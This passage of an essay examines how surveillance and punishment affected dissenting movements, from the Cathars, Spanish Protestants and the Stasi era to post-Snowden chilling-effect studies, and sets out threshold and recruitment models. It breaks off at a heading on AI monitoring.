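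This openness depended on officials who chose to tolerate it. The Berlin police had kept files on homosexual men since the nineteenth century, partly to deal with blackmail, while leaving most of the bars alone. Hitler took power in January 1933, and the organised movement was gone within months. The government closed well-known bars and banned the magazines. On 6 May Nazi students ransacked Hirschfeld's institute, and four days later they burned much of its library. Hirschfeld, who was abroad at the time, never returned.

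The Nazi regime widened Paragraph 175 in 1935 to cover almost any sexual contact between men. Annual convictions rose from under a thousand in 1934 to more than eight thousand in 1938, and courts convicted about 50,000 men in the Nazi years. Police used existing files, denunciations and seized address books, and they pressed each arrested man for other names. It is uncertain how many arrests began with papers from the institute. The police could use information that earlier officials had gathered for milder purposes. People in Russia who were once openly gay face a similar danger from the current prosecutions there.

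Secrecy might have saved some members of the German movement, but it would not have saved the movement as an organisation, which had to argue in public to change the law. West Germany kept the 1935 version of Paragraph 175 until 1969 and convicted roughly 50,000 more men under it, so the defeat of the Nazis did not restore the law as it stood in 1932, let alone bring the repeal that had seemed close.

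### What went undetected

The American evidence for Marlinspike's argument about undetected lawbreaking is strongest on private relationships. Two early Mattachine members, Konrad Stevens and James Gruber, were a couple. Stevens's mother and sister knew about them, and the sister, who had watched Gruber get on with her children, thought both were fine people. The two women joined the Mattachine Foundation's work and attended discussion groups, one of which met in their house. This is a small example of the first-hand experience Marlinspike's argument depends on, and both men would have been in prison if the police had caught every couple.

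Public meeting places were not very secret. The FBI watched gay bars, local police raided them, and the beach in Santa Monica was open to anyone. These places lasted because the authorities did not close all of them or arrest everyone there. Private living rooms offered more secrecy, so people who would never have entered a bar could speak there. The Mattachine Society and the Daughters of Bilitis both grew out of meetings in living rooms.

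*ONE* and *The Ladder* went through the federal mail, and agents read them, but the readers' names were better hidden. If the government had known every subscriber and told every employer, the magazines would still have been legal after 1958, but few people with a job to lose would have ordered them. Identifying every reader could have crippled the movement without a single conviction for sodomy.

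The strongest evidence against Marlinspike's argument comes from Illinois, which in 1961 became the first state to repeal its sodomy law. Lawyers drafted the repeal as part of a general revision of the criminal code, with little help from gay organisations, so it did not depend on the public having grown used to gay couples. But the reformers had argued partly that police could not enforce such laws in private homes, and that the laws mainly helped blackmailers and encouraged arbitrary arrests. Perfect enforcement would have removed much of their case.

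## Where suppression succeeded and where heavy surveillance did not

Abolitionists, Baptists and the early gay-rights groups left heirs who kept their papers and wrote their histories. A movement the authorities wiped out usually has nobody to do this, so the movements people remember are not a fair sample of those that existed.

Studying only the movements that survived can be badly misleading. Suppose 100 movements begin, 80 under lax policing and 20 under close policing, and one in ten survives in each group. Eight of the ten survivors lived under lax policing, so a researcher who studied only those ten would probably conclude that lax policing had saved them, although it made no difference. To avoid this mistake, the researcher would also need to know about the 90 that died.

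Very little may remain of movements that were successfully suppressed. In 1550 Spanish inquisitors intercepted a letter from a believer who had fled to Paris, containing a consoling dialogue between Jesus Christ and "the little church" in Seville, a hidden circle with Protestant leanings. *Evangelismo y sensibilidad religiosa en la Sevilla del Quinientos* (Boeglin, 2005) reports that the dialogue has disappeared, but the questions the inquisitors sent to Paris about it survive. They wanted to know who belonged to the little church, who its pastor was and which books it read. The Inquisition also confiscated the group's sermons, so historians have to reconstruct the preaching of its leader, Juan Gil, partly from what nuns later confessed about him.

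The movements known to have failed are a skewed sample too. Historians learn about most of them from persecutors who kept good records, which probably makes record-keeping look more important than it was. Historians cannot count groups that broke up out of fear before any official wrote down their names.

### The registers of Languedoc

In the early thirteenth century many people in Languedoc, now in southern France, supported preachers who taught that God had not made the visible world and that the Church's sacraments were worthless. Historians usually call these preachers and their followers Cathars, though some doubt that they ever formed a single church. The papacy first tried war, in a crusade that began in 1209. The attackers at Béziers could not tell heretics from Catholics, and by one famous account a papal legate told them to kill everybody, since God would know his own. Ormerod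 and Roach (2003), in *The Medieval Inquisition*, argue that indiscriminate killing failed and that specialist inquisitors, who began work after 1231, did better by targeting the people with the most contacts.

The largest surviving record of their work comes from two Dominican friars, Bernard of Caux and John of St Pierre. From May 1245 to August 1246 they summoned people parish by parish from the countryside around Toulouse to testify in the city. More than 5,000 depositions survive in a copy made around 1260, and the University of York's *Toulouse BM MS 609* translates a few of them.

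Witnesses swore to tell the truth about themselves and others, living or dead. They named the heretics they had seen, the house where they saw them, the other people there and roughly when it happened. They also had to say whether they had bowed to the heretics, believed them, given them anything, escorted them or heard them preach. One woman reported selling wine to a man who, she later heard, had bought it for heretics.

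The friars could check one witness against another. Peter Bernard Prosat, an acolyte, testified that Bernard of Quiriès had urinated on his head in a workshop twenty-six years earlier to insult the Church, and he listed the bystanders. One of them, Bernard Lapassa, confirmed the story but could not remember who else had been there. The friars could also check witnesses against their own past statements. Two people in the York selection took care to mention that they had seen no heretics since confessing to an earlier inquisitor, Brother Ferrier. They had reason to be careful, because anyone who returned to heresy after renouncing it risked burning.

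The friars did not learn everything. At Mas-Saintes-Puelles, the first village in the register, 311 of the 412 witnesses swore they had never had dealings with heretics. The other 101 named 297 people between them. A clerk noted beside Ermengarde Boer's testimony that she could say more. Three days later she testified again and named seventeen people. Almost all of the seventeen also testified, but none mentioned her. The friars may have cared more about some families than others, so the register is a poor guide to how many heretics the village had.

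No official had watched most of these meetings. Many had taken place ten or twenty years earlier, when the people attending had little reason to think that a neighbour's memory of the evening would become written evidence. Surveillance in Languedoc was retrospective, and it needed only a minority of people to talk. *Inquisition and Medieval Society* (Given, 2018) stresses how aggressively the inquisitors used the developing techniques of writing and record-keeping.

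Inquisitors also learned which punishments worked. Ormerod and Roach describe 224 penitents from Gourdon, north of Cahors, in 1241–42. The inquisitors sent 69 per cent of them on pilgrimages and made about a third wear yellow crosses, but they imprisoned nobody. Churchmen soon worried that penitents who travelled would spread heresy. In 1246 inquisitors imprisoned 23 of 207 suspects, or 11 per cent, and by the early fourteenth century the share imprisoned in Toulouse was above 60 per cent. The crosses isolated people because anyone seen with a cross-wearer might fall under suspicion too, and they did so without the expense of a jail. By 1246 the authorities had to forbid people from ridiculing cross-wearers or refusing to do business with them.

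Later inquisitors went after the people who held the network together. In 1293 inquisitors in Pavia sent a spy into what is now Slovenia to find William, a heretic from Milan. Franciscan "hunters" then brought him back for trial and burning. In the handbook he finished in 1323–24, the inquisitor Bernard Gui tells readers to ask who brought heretics to a house and who escorted them away.

Even so, suppression took most of a century. Catholic writers thought the danger had passed by 1274, but around 1300 ten preachers led a revival that caused panic in the Church. The authorities burned the last known Cathar preacher in 1321.

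Ormerod and Roach compare the movement to a disease spreading through a network in which a few people have very many contacts. Their evidence for this is qualitative, and the better methods arrived just as the Cathars were losing their protectors. The war ended in 1229 with a treaty that brought the region under the control of the French crown, and Montségur, a mountain fortress where Cathars took refuge, fell in 1244. Ormerod and Roach also claim that France and Italy saw no further organised religious dissent until the Reformation. But the Waldensians, whom inquisitors also hunted, survived in remote Alpine valleys until they joined the Reformation in the sixteenth century. Refuge may therefore have mattered as much as the quality of the inquisitors' files.

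### Seville and Valladolid

The inquisitors in Seville had years of warning about the little church. They first investigated Gil, a cathedral canon and popular preacher, in 1541, and in 1552 they made him recant in public. His sentence was mild, a year in prison and a ten-year ban on saying Mass. Some of the inquisitors thought the accusations came from quarrels among the clergy.

In 1555, according to a tract that Spanish exiles published later, a woman named Leonor Gómez went to the Inquisition during a mental breakdown and reported more than 300 Lutherans in the city. The judges did not believe her and handed her back to the priest looking after her, Francisco de Zafra, who was himself in the movement. Boeglin thinks the number was too high but finds the story plausible. If it is true, the inquisitors failed at the second of the five steps of suppression, reading what they had collected.

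The inquisitors found proof in the autumn of 1557 because of a delivery mistake. Julián Hernández had smuggled Protestant books across France and Spain and was delivering them to people on a list. He gave an anti-papal pamphlet to a devout Catholic, who took it to the Inquisition. Hernández fled, but the inquisitors' men caught him in the Sierra Morena.

The prisoners' confessions led to further arrests, but most of the arrests took more than two years. Boeglin infers from the small number of witnesses in most cases that there were several circles with little contact between them, which is the advantage a cell structure should give. By June 1559 the jail was so full that the inquisitors asked permission to hold prisoners in private houses. The separation between circles gave some people time to escape, but it did not save the movement, because the inquisitors could keep their prisoners for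 years while they pursued the rest.

The Seville tribunal sentenced 130 people from Spain and Portugal for Protestantism between 1559 and 1565. It sent 38 of them to the stake and burned effigies of 22 who had fled or died. After 1565 the city had almost no new cases. In Valladolid the Inquisition convicted about sixty people, mostly nobles and clergy. Boeglin reports that most of this smaller group agreed not to betray one another, but the Inquisition still destroyed it.

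Ordinary people were often on the Inquisition's side. Executed Today's *1559* quotes the historian Joseph Pérez, who describes a "blast of hysteria" in Castile, where inquisitors came from Cuenca and Murcia to help and prisoners were given special protection from crowds that wanted to lynch them. Seville was more divided, and on some mornings people found protests posted on church doors. Afterwards the Inquisition published a longer list of banned books, searched ships more systematically and closed every bookshop in a city for a day without warning to inspect the stock.

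It is unclear how much of this success was due to the Inquisition. Ruiz de Pablos (2018), in *Carlos V y su persecución del Protestantismo*, reports that in 1565 the Inquisition doubted it had eliminated Lutheranism and knew of suspects it could not arrest for lack of proof. Officials kept finding Protestant circles well into the 1570s, especially near the French border. He also describes the argument that Spanish nobles could not shelter dissenters as German princes did, because the crown had grown too strong after defeating the revolt of the Comuneros in 1521. *The disenrollments of the reform* attributes Lutheranism's weak hold on the peninsula to Catholic values formed during the long wars against Muslim rulers. If that is the main reason, the movement had poor prospects even without the Inquisition. Boeglin's evidence suggests otherwise for Seville, where Gil drew large crowds and the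 movement attracted merchants, doctors, bricklayers and many women.

### East Germany's informers

Seville's tribunal had three inquisitors, later five. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, employed far more people than any persecutor in Languedoc or Spain. BStU, the Stasi records archive, counts 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) cites a study by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs for the same number of informers in 1989, and puts the population at 16 million. That is one full-time employee for every 176 people and one informer for every 85, or one for every 57 when both groups are combined. Many informers reported little, and some lived in West Germany, so these ratios overstate how closely the Stasi watched the average person.

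The Stasi watched opponents much more closely. Vera Wollenberger, a peace activist, learned after the state had collapsed that her husband had been informing on her. At least two of the political groups that activists founded in the autumn of 1989 had leaders who were working for the Stasi: Ibrahim Böhme of the Social Democrats and Wolfgang Schnur of Democratic Awakening. The government could have arrested the hard core of the opposition in one night. In June 1989 the Stasi had told the leadership that this core was about sixty people, out of some 2,500 members in about 160 groups.

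The Stasi had moved away from mass arrests in the 1970s. A 1976 directive set out methods it called *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition". Officers spread rumours about a person, arranged failures at work or led members of a group to suspect one another. The victim often couldn't prove that anything had happened, and the state avoided a trial. East Germany wanted diplomatic recognition and depended on West German loans, so its leaders, for much the same reason as their Soviet counterparts, wanted to avoid bad publicity. The state's agreement with the Protestant churches also gave the groups somewhere to meet.

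When the Stasi did use force, it often had to back down. In November 1987 it raided an environmental library in the rooms of a Berlin church and arrested several people. Supporters held vigils, West German television covered them, and the authorities soon released the prisoners. In January 1988 the Stasi arrested activists around an official march and pressed some of the best known to leave for the West. These departures weakened the groups, but the West also gave East German dissidents a refuge and a broadcaster.

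The crowds in East Germany in 1989 were far larger than the opposition the Stasi had on file. Hungary opened its border with Austria in September, and tens of thousands of East Germans left. In Leipzig, people had gathered every Monday for years at prayers for peace in the Nikolai Church. The Stasi knew about these gatherings, which turned into marches that autumn. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched, nearly thirty times as many as the Stasi had counted in all the opposition groups. Most did not belong to any opposition group. Informers could report that people were discontented, but they could not predict who would join a march once thousands of others were on the street. Kuran explained the surprise of 1989 by preference falsification. People had hidden their opinions from one another as well as from the state, so nobody knew how many would protest.

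The state was still prepared to use violence that week. On 7 and 8 October police in East Berlin beat and arrested demonstrators, and in Leipzig the authorities assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and militia. But stopping the march would probably have required shooting, and no clear order came from Berlin in time. The acting party chief in Leipzig pulled his forces back. Soviet tanks had put down an uprising in June 1953, but this time Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. The party removed its leader, Erich Honecker, nine days after the march, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

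Münkel's *State Security* describes the Stasi as "the shield and sword of the Party". Its work probably did a good deal to hold down organised groups and keep the opposition small and isolated between 1953 and 1989. The Stasi had completed the first three steps of suppression, but the fourth, deciding whether to act, belonged to party leaders, who were divided, unsure of Soviet help and unwilling to shoot into a crowd of 70,000.

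As the state collapsed, the Stasi tried to destroy millions of documents. Deutschlandmuseum's *Exorcizing the Stasi* (1991) recounts how many were saved, including some that officers had shredded and packed into sacks. Historians know about Böhme and Schnur because the Stasi's opponents won, since most of those files would probably still be secret if they had lost.

### The cases side by side

The table compares these cases with the earlier ones. Willingness to punish means the authorities were ready to keep jailing, killing or otherwise removing the people they found. Refuge means a place or institution where members could carry on largely beyond the authorities' reach.

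| Movement | Detecting members | Willingness to punish | Refuge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern abolitionists | Easy, since they signed their work | Low, apart from mobs | Free states | Grew |
| Antislavery societies in the South | Easy for neighbours | High | Only by moving north | Vanished by the late 1830s |
| Christians under Decius | Uncertain for those who stayed away | High but brief | Countryside, hiding places | Many gave in, church recovered |
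| Enslaved Christians' secret worship | Patchy at night | Beatings, seldom removal | Swamps and cabins | Survived |
| Unregistered Soviet Baptists | Good for worshippers, poor for printers | Prison for some | None at home | Survived |
| Chinese house churches since 1979 | Good in many places | Often low, stricter from 2018 | None | Survived, often with many members |
| Moscow Chronicle | Good for editors, poor for readers | Hesitant, then high from about 1979 | Only by emigrating | Stopped in 1983 |
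| Lithuanian Catholic Chronicle | Mixed | Prison for some | Parishes | Lasted until 1989 |
| Polish underground publishers | Mixed | High after 1981, then amnesties | Helpers at home and abroad | Survived |
| American gay-rights groups | Good for leaders, poor for subscribers | High for individuals, low for groups | None | Grew |
| German gay movement from 1933 | Easy | Very high | Only abroad | Gone within months |
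| Cathars | Good once the registers existed | High | Mostly lost by 1244 | Gone by the 1320s |
| Protestants in Seville and Valladolid | Poor, then good from 1557 | Low, then very high | Only abroad | Nearly gone by 1565 |
| East German opposition | Very good | Moderate, then none at the decisive moment | Churches, West Germany | Won in 1989 |

The authorities' willingness to punish fits the outcomes best. In five of the fourteen rows, they eventually removed most of the leaders or members they could find and kept doing so, and all five movements or organisations ended: the Southern antislavery societies, the Moscow Chronicle, the German gay movement, the Cathars and the Spanish Protestants. In the other nine, officials had no law to use, spared most people, stopped early or lost their nerve, and the movement survived.

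Detection is a much worse predictor. The Stasi knew its opponents far better than the inquisitors in Seville knew theirs in 1556. But detection was good in all five movements that ended, at least by the time they ended, so authorities may need good detection as well to destroy a movement. Refuge falls in between as a predictor. Members of the five movements had little or no refuge unless they left, but the Soviet Baptists had none at home either and survived.

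Fourteen cases are too few to settle this, and they are not a random sample. Survivors are heavily over-represented, and three of the cases involve the same agency, the KGB. A government's willingness to repress is hard to judge independently of the result, since one that destroyed a movement looks determined in hindsight. The influence may also run the other way, from a movement's size to the government's willingness, because burning a few dozen people in Seville takes much less resolve than firing on 70,000 in Leipzig. The pattern depends on some debatable classifications. If Poland's martial law counts as sustained repression, one movement survived it and the pattern has an exception. A better test would list every dissenting group recorded in police and court archives over some period, and only then find out what became of each.

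## How watching silences people and when it stops a movement growing

Police and court files cannot show how many people surveillance frightened away. That number matters because a movement grows only if newcomers are willing to take a risk.

Judges and scholars have long doubted that anybody could measure this chilling effect. Jon Penney reviews these doubts in his 2016 article *Chilling Effects*. In 1972 the US Supreme Court rejected a complaint that the Army's data-gathering inhibited speech, because the people who brought it could show no specific harm. In 2013 it called similar fears about the National Security Agency (NSA) "too speculative". Frederick Schauer, who wrote an early classic account of chilling effects, admitted that the theory's assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". The effect is hard to measure because it consists of things people did not do, and asking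 them about it is unreliable, since anybody can claim to have held back.

Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 let researchers compare people's behaviour before and after the public learned about NSA surveillance. The NSA had been collecting data from internet companies for years, so the surveillance itself did not change that month.

### Wikipedia readers after June 2013

Penney chose Wikipedia because it publishes how often people view each article. To pick articles that might worry readers, he used a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The list's terrorism category, which includes "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", gave him forty-eight articles with about 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

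He fitted one straight line to the monthly views before the disclosures and another to the views afterwards. A gap between the lines at June 2013 would indicate a sudden fall, and a change in slope would indicate a longer-lasting one. The published version of *Chilling Effects* gives these results for the sudden fall:

| Articles | Fall in June 2013 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | Over 30% | Yes |
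| The same without "Hamas" | Just under 25% | Yes |
| 30 on terrorism that raters found most sensitive | About 26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies | About 19% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges | About 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | About 15% | Yes |

Penney dropped the article on Hamas because wars in Gaza sharply increased its readership in two of the months. Views of the remaining articles rose by about 41,000 a month before the disclosures and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

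The last row matters most. If Wikipedia as a whole lost 15 per cent of its traffic that month, fear of surveillance can explain only about 10 or 11 points of the fall in terrorism articles. Penney makes this subtraction himself, but the larger figures were repeated more widely. Keller, in *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, reported that traffic "plummeted almost 30 percent".

Even the smaller figure depends on which articles go into the comparison. In the April 2016 draft of *Chilling Effects*, the articles on security agencies lost about 1,100 views, which is next to nothing. In the published version, Penney used a slightly different set of articles, removed two outliers and found a loss of about 91,000 views. That fall was not statistically significant, but with only thirty-two monthly figures a real fall could easily fail to reach significance. Correcting for the tendency of each month to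 resemble the one before reduced the security articles' fall to 7 per cent and left the terrorism articles' fall at 25 per cent, which helps Penney's case.

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that the study counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. The figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered every platform, so they would have kept rising even if desktop reading was declining. A gradual move to phones could account for much of the downward slope after June 2013, though it is a poor explanation for a drop within one month.

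Penney also asked 415 people recruited online to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average was 2.62, below the scale's midpoint of 3, so people leaned slightly towards not avoiding the topics, though Penney reads the result as a sign that they would. Nobody had been prosecuted for reading Wikipedia, and Penney thinks readers feared something vaguer than punishment, such as officials labelling them as deviant.

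### Search terms in eleven countries

Penney modelled his study on Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), which followed 282 Google search terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. The terms came from the Homeland Security list, Google's most popular searches that year, and a group of young people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who supplied embarrassing ones. Nearly 6,000 people online each rated one term on measures that included how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the government or a friend.

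Marthews and Tucker compared each term with its own earlier popularity and with the other terms in the same week. Terms that raters thought more likely than average to cause trouble with the government fell by about two points on Google's index, or 3.3 points in the United States, and they put the overall fall at roughly 10 per cent. Outside the United States, people also searched less for terms that might embarrass them in front of a friend. Marthews and Tucker repeated the test on 2012 data, as if the disclosure had happened that June, and found no effect, so an ordinary summer dip is unlikely to be the cause.

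The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because it varied between versions of the paper. In *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), Tucker put the American fall at about 5 per cent. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) described the early result as a small but definite change in the United States and not elsewhere, while searches in general were still increasing. The 2015 version found a fall in the other countries as well.

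Google publishes only a relative index, so nobody outside the company can work out how many searches disappeared. Google was also a minor search engine in China and South Korea. The raters saw little danger in the terms, giving words on the Homeland Security list, which included "agriculture", an average of 1.62 out of 5 for trouble with the government.

The effect may also have been brief. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* quotes Penney as saying that the dip in searches lasted only a few months. A movement that recruits over decades could recover from that, provided people had stopped worrying and not just found other ways to look things up.

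### Voicing an unpopular opinion

Reading is private, but a movement also needs people who will speak. People who think they are in the minority say less, which makes their view look even rarer. Social scientists call this the spiral of silence. Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher, tested whether surveillance makes it worse in a study announced in Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*. She reminded some randomly chosen participants that the government monitors what people do online. Everyone then read an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State and said whether they would comment on or share it.

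The reminder of surveillance had its clearest effect on people who thought the surveillance was justified, who became less willing to speak when they believed most others disagreed with them. Among people who thought it unjustified, believing they were in the minority made little difference. This suggests that surveillance may not silence its opponents first, and that a government could quieten many people by persuading them that it watches for their own good. The experiment measured what people said they would do about a single post, which may be a poor guide to what they would risk for a cause they cared about.

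The survey evidence is mixed. Marthews and Tucker mention a survey by the writers' organisation PEN in which 28 per cent of the members who replied said they had censored themselves after the disclosures, though writers worried about surveillance were probably more likely to reply. Keller cites a survey of Muslim Americans, who had more reason than most to expect official attention. In that survey, 77.2 per cent said they knew no other Muslims who had changed their behaviour online. This is evidence against widespread self-censorship, although people who stop reading something may not tell their friends.

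Other studies found little effect on behaviour. *Chilling Effects* describes an experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert in which the risk that others would learn online about participants' embarrassing conduct did not make them behave more alike. Hermstrüwer and Dickert concluded that fears of conformity might be overstated. A larger literature on the "privacy paradox" finds that people who say they care about privacy often do little to protect it. The response to Snowden fits this pattern fairly well. By the end of 2013, DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy, still had 0.4 per cent of Google's traffic.

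Mass surveillance may frighten people less because it singles nobody out. Tucker, in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, a chapter written with Marthews, contrasts it with a police car parked at the roadside, which makes a driver react at once because it signals interest in that driver. She still concludes that mass surveillance has a meaningful chilling effect, though the evidence supports a modest one. Readers avoided perhaps a tenth of what they would otherwise have looked up, in countries where almost nobody expected to be punished for it. This is much weaker evidence about what people do when neighbours have already lost jobs or gone to prison.

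### East Germany after the informers

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied people who had lived under a harsher system, that of the Stasi. They compared counties on either side of administrative borders, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places where people were already discontented. Neighbouring counties could be alike in most respects but have different numbers of informers because they came under different Stasi offices. The economists used only the part of this difference that came from how the Stasi was organised.

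In parts of East Germany with more informers, people trusted each other and institutions less after reunification, and the difference persisted. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016), by Lichter and colleagues, also found less social activity in these places and more people moving away through the 1990s and 2000s. A 2019 version also reports lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment.

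The design assumes that the neighbouring counties differed in nothing else that affects trust, which is hard to be sure of because the same borders also separated other branches of government. The people studied had also learned how many informers there had been, so some of their distrust may date from the 1990s, when thousands of East Germans opened their files and found that friends had informed on them. Whatever its source, distrust is bad for a movement because it leaves members with fewer people they can approach.

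### Hidden opinions

Dissenters also have to guess what other people think, because people may misrepresent their views in public, which Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. In his broader theory of how people choose what to say in public, a person weighs how far speaking will bring about the outcome she wants, how other people will treat her for it, and how much it bothers her to deny what she believes. One voice rarely changes the outcome, so the choice usually depends on the other two. Surveillance makes honesty riskier because someone hostile is more likely to hear.

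Suppose that sixty people in a village of a hundred privately oppose a law, but only five say so. Each of the other fifty-five sees five opponents, concludes that the law is popular, and has one more reason to keep quiet. The government could be wrong too, because its informers hear the same public statements as everybody else. If a silent opponent dies and a convert takes his place, nobody sees a change, and the private majority could grow for years without anybody knowing it existed.

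### Granovetter's crowd

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on one person in a group. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person will join. His example was a riot, but the reasoning applies to any act that feels safer in company.

Imagine 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99.

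1. The person with threshold 0 needs no company and starts.
2. The person with threshold 1 now sees one participant and joins.
3. The person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are taking part.

If a single threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person starts as before, but everybody else now needs to see at least two participants, so the crowd stays at one. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, and a survey of the square would have found practically identical opinions on the two days. An observer who knew only the outcomes would probably have concluded that the first crowd was furious and the second content.

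Surveillance can have this effect by making people slightly more cautious. If every threshold in the square rises by one, nobody will go first. The police could also arrest the one person with a threshold of 0, who in a repressive state is quite likely already in their files.

The example is fragile because it has exactly one person at each threshold. With two people at each threshold from 0 to 49, changing one person's threshold from 1 to 2 would not matter, since the two who started would be enough to bring in everyone with a threshold of 1 or 2. Real thresholds probably cluster in ways nobody can observe in advance, and people watch their friends more closely than they watch a crowd. The model is therefore better at explaining why a calm country can erupt than at predicting whether it will.

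Hiding also makes recruitment harder. A secret movement may have many members, but a frightened sympathiser can't count them, so they don't add to the number he needs to see before he joins. Open marches show a movement's size much better, which is one reason movements that began in living rooms later took to the streets.

### An illustrative model of recruitment

Granovetter's model describes people joining an open act within hours. Most of the movements in the earlier sections grew slowly, as one person quietly sounded out another, and each attempt carried a risk. A simple model with invented numbers can show the arithmetic of that process.

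Each member approaches up to N people, one at a time, and a share q of the approaches succeed. Each approach has a chance d, the exposure rate, of leading the authorities to identify and remove the recruiter. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new members each member brings in. Each round of recruits is larger than the last when R is above one, and the movement shrinks when R is below one.

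A member makes his first approach for certain. He makes the second only if the first did not expose him, which has a chance of 1 − d, and the third with a chance of (1 − d)². The expected number of approaches is the sum of these chances up to the Nth:

1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … + (1 − d)ᴺ⁻¹ = (1 − (1 − d)ᴺ) / d

Multiplying by the share that succeed gives

R = q(1 − (1 − d)ᴺ) / d

When d is zero, R is qN. With q at 5 per cent and N at 40, a member who is never caught brings in two others. The last column tracks a movement that starts with 100 members over five rounds.

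| Exposure rate per approach | Members removed within 40 approaches | R | Recruits in the fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.00 | 3,200 |
| 1% | 33% | 1.66 | about 1,240 |
| 2% | 55% | 1.39 | about 510 |
| 3% | 70% | 1.17 | about 220 |
| 4% | 80% | 1.01 | about 100 |
| 5% | 87% | 0.87 | about 50 |

The movement does well in the first few rows. At an exposure rate of 1 per cent, the authorities remove a third of the members, but the movement still grows twelvefold in five rounds. The number of arrests alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a government is winning.

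The last two rows favour the government. Growth stops at an exposure rate of about 4 per cent, when the authorities miss 96 of every 100 approaches. To reach that rate, each of the five steps of suppression needs to work only about 53 per cent of the time (0.53⁵ ≈ 0.04). A police force that fails at each step nearly half the time could therefore end this movement.

Approaching more people will not always save the movement. As N grows, R approaches q/d. If an approach is at least as likely to expose the recruiter as to win a recruit, R stays below one however many people each member approaches. With a success rate of 5 per cent, for example, any exposure rate of 5 per cent or more keeps R below one. For the movement to grow, its members would then have to become more persuasive or harder to catch.

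Luck also matters when a movement is small, because R is an average and a founder may meet only people who say no. With these numbers, a movement that begins with one person dies out about 19 per cent of the time even if nobody is watching. At an exposure rate of 1 per cent, this rises to about 39 per cent, although R is still well above one. With three founders and the same exposure rate, it is about 6 per cent, so weak surveillance is most dangerous to a moral view that very few people hold yet.

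### Betrayal and the use of cells

The analysis so far assumes that one member's exposure does not endanger the others. In practice the police question him, search his home and read his address book. If each exposure also leads the authorities to m other members, it removes 1 + m people, and an average member's risk per approach rises from d to roughly d(1 + m).

At an exposure rate of 1 per cent, R is 1.66 if nobody betrays anybody. If each exposure leads to the loss of one other member, R falls to about 1.39, and with three others to about 1.01. With five it is about 0.76, and the movement disappears. The police are no better at catching recruiters than they were in the growing movement of the second row, but each recruiter they catch leads them to more members.

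Cell structure, which the early Mattachine members used, lowers m, the number of people a movement loses with each exposure. If the movement that loses five people with each exposure reorganises so that it loses only two, R goes back up to 1.17, even if the police expose members just as often.

Precautions can cancel the gain they bring. Cells that admit only friends of friends have fewer people to approach. If this cuts N from 40 to 30 while m is 2, R is almost exactly 1.00, so the movement would survive longer than without cells but would not grow. Since cells also hide the movement's size from sympathisers with high thresholds, a group can reasonably give up some secrecy once the danger has fallen.

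### Fear without arrests

The chilling effect lowers both N and q, because frightened members approach fewer people and frightened listeners are less likely to say yes. If members halved their approaches from 40 to 20, R would fall to exactly one even without arrests. With an exposure rate of 1 per cent, the same halving would reduce R to about 0.91. The KGB's warnings probably worked largely in this way, since they left nearly everyone free but made many of them stop.

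A chilling effect the size of the one after Snowden would do much less. If members made 10 per cent fewer approaches, in line with the fall in Penney's data after removing the general decline in traffic, R at an exposure rate of 1 per cent would drop from 1.66 to about 1.52. A 25 per cent cut would leave it at 1.30. Penney's data cover reading an encyclopaedia, not recruiting, so this is only a rough guide to scale. But it suggests that awareness of being watched, without visible punishment, would slow a movement that was spreading well and stop only one whose R was already close to 1.

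Schneier and Penney argue in Schneier on Security that surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority each add to the chilling effect, so a system combining them would have a far greater effect than any one alone. That may be right, but the studies of 2013 can't test it because they measure a single change in what people knew about a distant agency.

### What could overturn the arithmetic

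The model assumes that punishing members does not affect how persuasive the rest are, though often it does. At an exposure rate of 5 per cent the movement shrinks, but if indignation at the arrests raised the success rate from 5 to just under 6 per cent, its size would hold steady. The killing of Elijah Lovejoy seems to have had a similar effect on Northern opinion. A government can avoid this effect by hiding the punishment, so the discreet methods of the 1970s KGB and Stasi look more sensible than they would if judged only as leniency.

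It also treats every exposed member as permanently lost. The Baptists whom the Rostov police jailed for a fortnight could come home and carry on, so most of those arrests would hardly count towards d. An arrest does the damage shown in the table only if the state keeps the person away from their neighbours or frightens them into stopping.

A sensible recruiter begins with his closest friends, who are more likely to agree and less likely to inform. The movement can then spread easily within a family or congregation but stall when members would have to approach someone nobody can vouch for. Some people also have many more contacts than others. A few very active recruiters can keep the average number of recruits per member above one while most members bring in nobody, but the movement is then vulnerable if the police find those few.

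Some people join without anybody approaching them, because they grow up in the faith or listen to foreign broadcasts. If ten people join this way in every round, a movement with an R of 0.76 settles at about 42 members a round instead of vanishing, since 10 / (1 − 0.76) is roughly 42. A church can last for generations like this without converting its neighbours. A group whose children seldom share its cause lacks this steady supply of new members.

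The exposure rate also probably changes as a movement grows. Officers can follow, and courts can try, only a limited number of people, so each approach may become safer once a movement passes a certain size. That would give a government a strong reason to act early, when a few arrests are enough to stop the movement. It also means that a movement that grew during a quiet period might survive policing that would have ended it at the start.

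## What AI monitoring can do now and its measured effect on dissent

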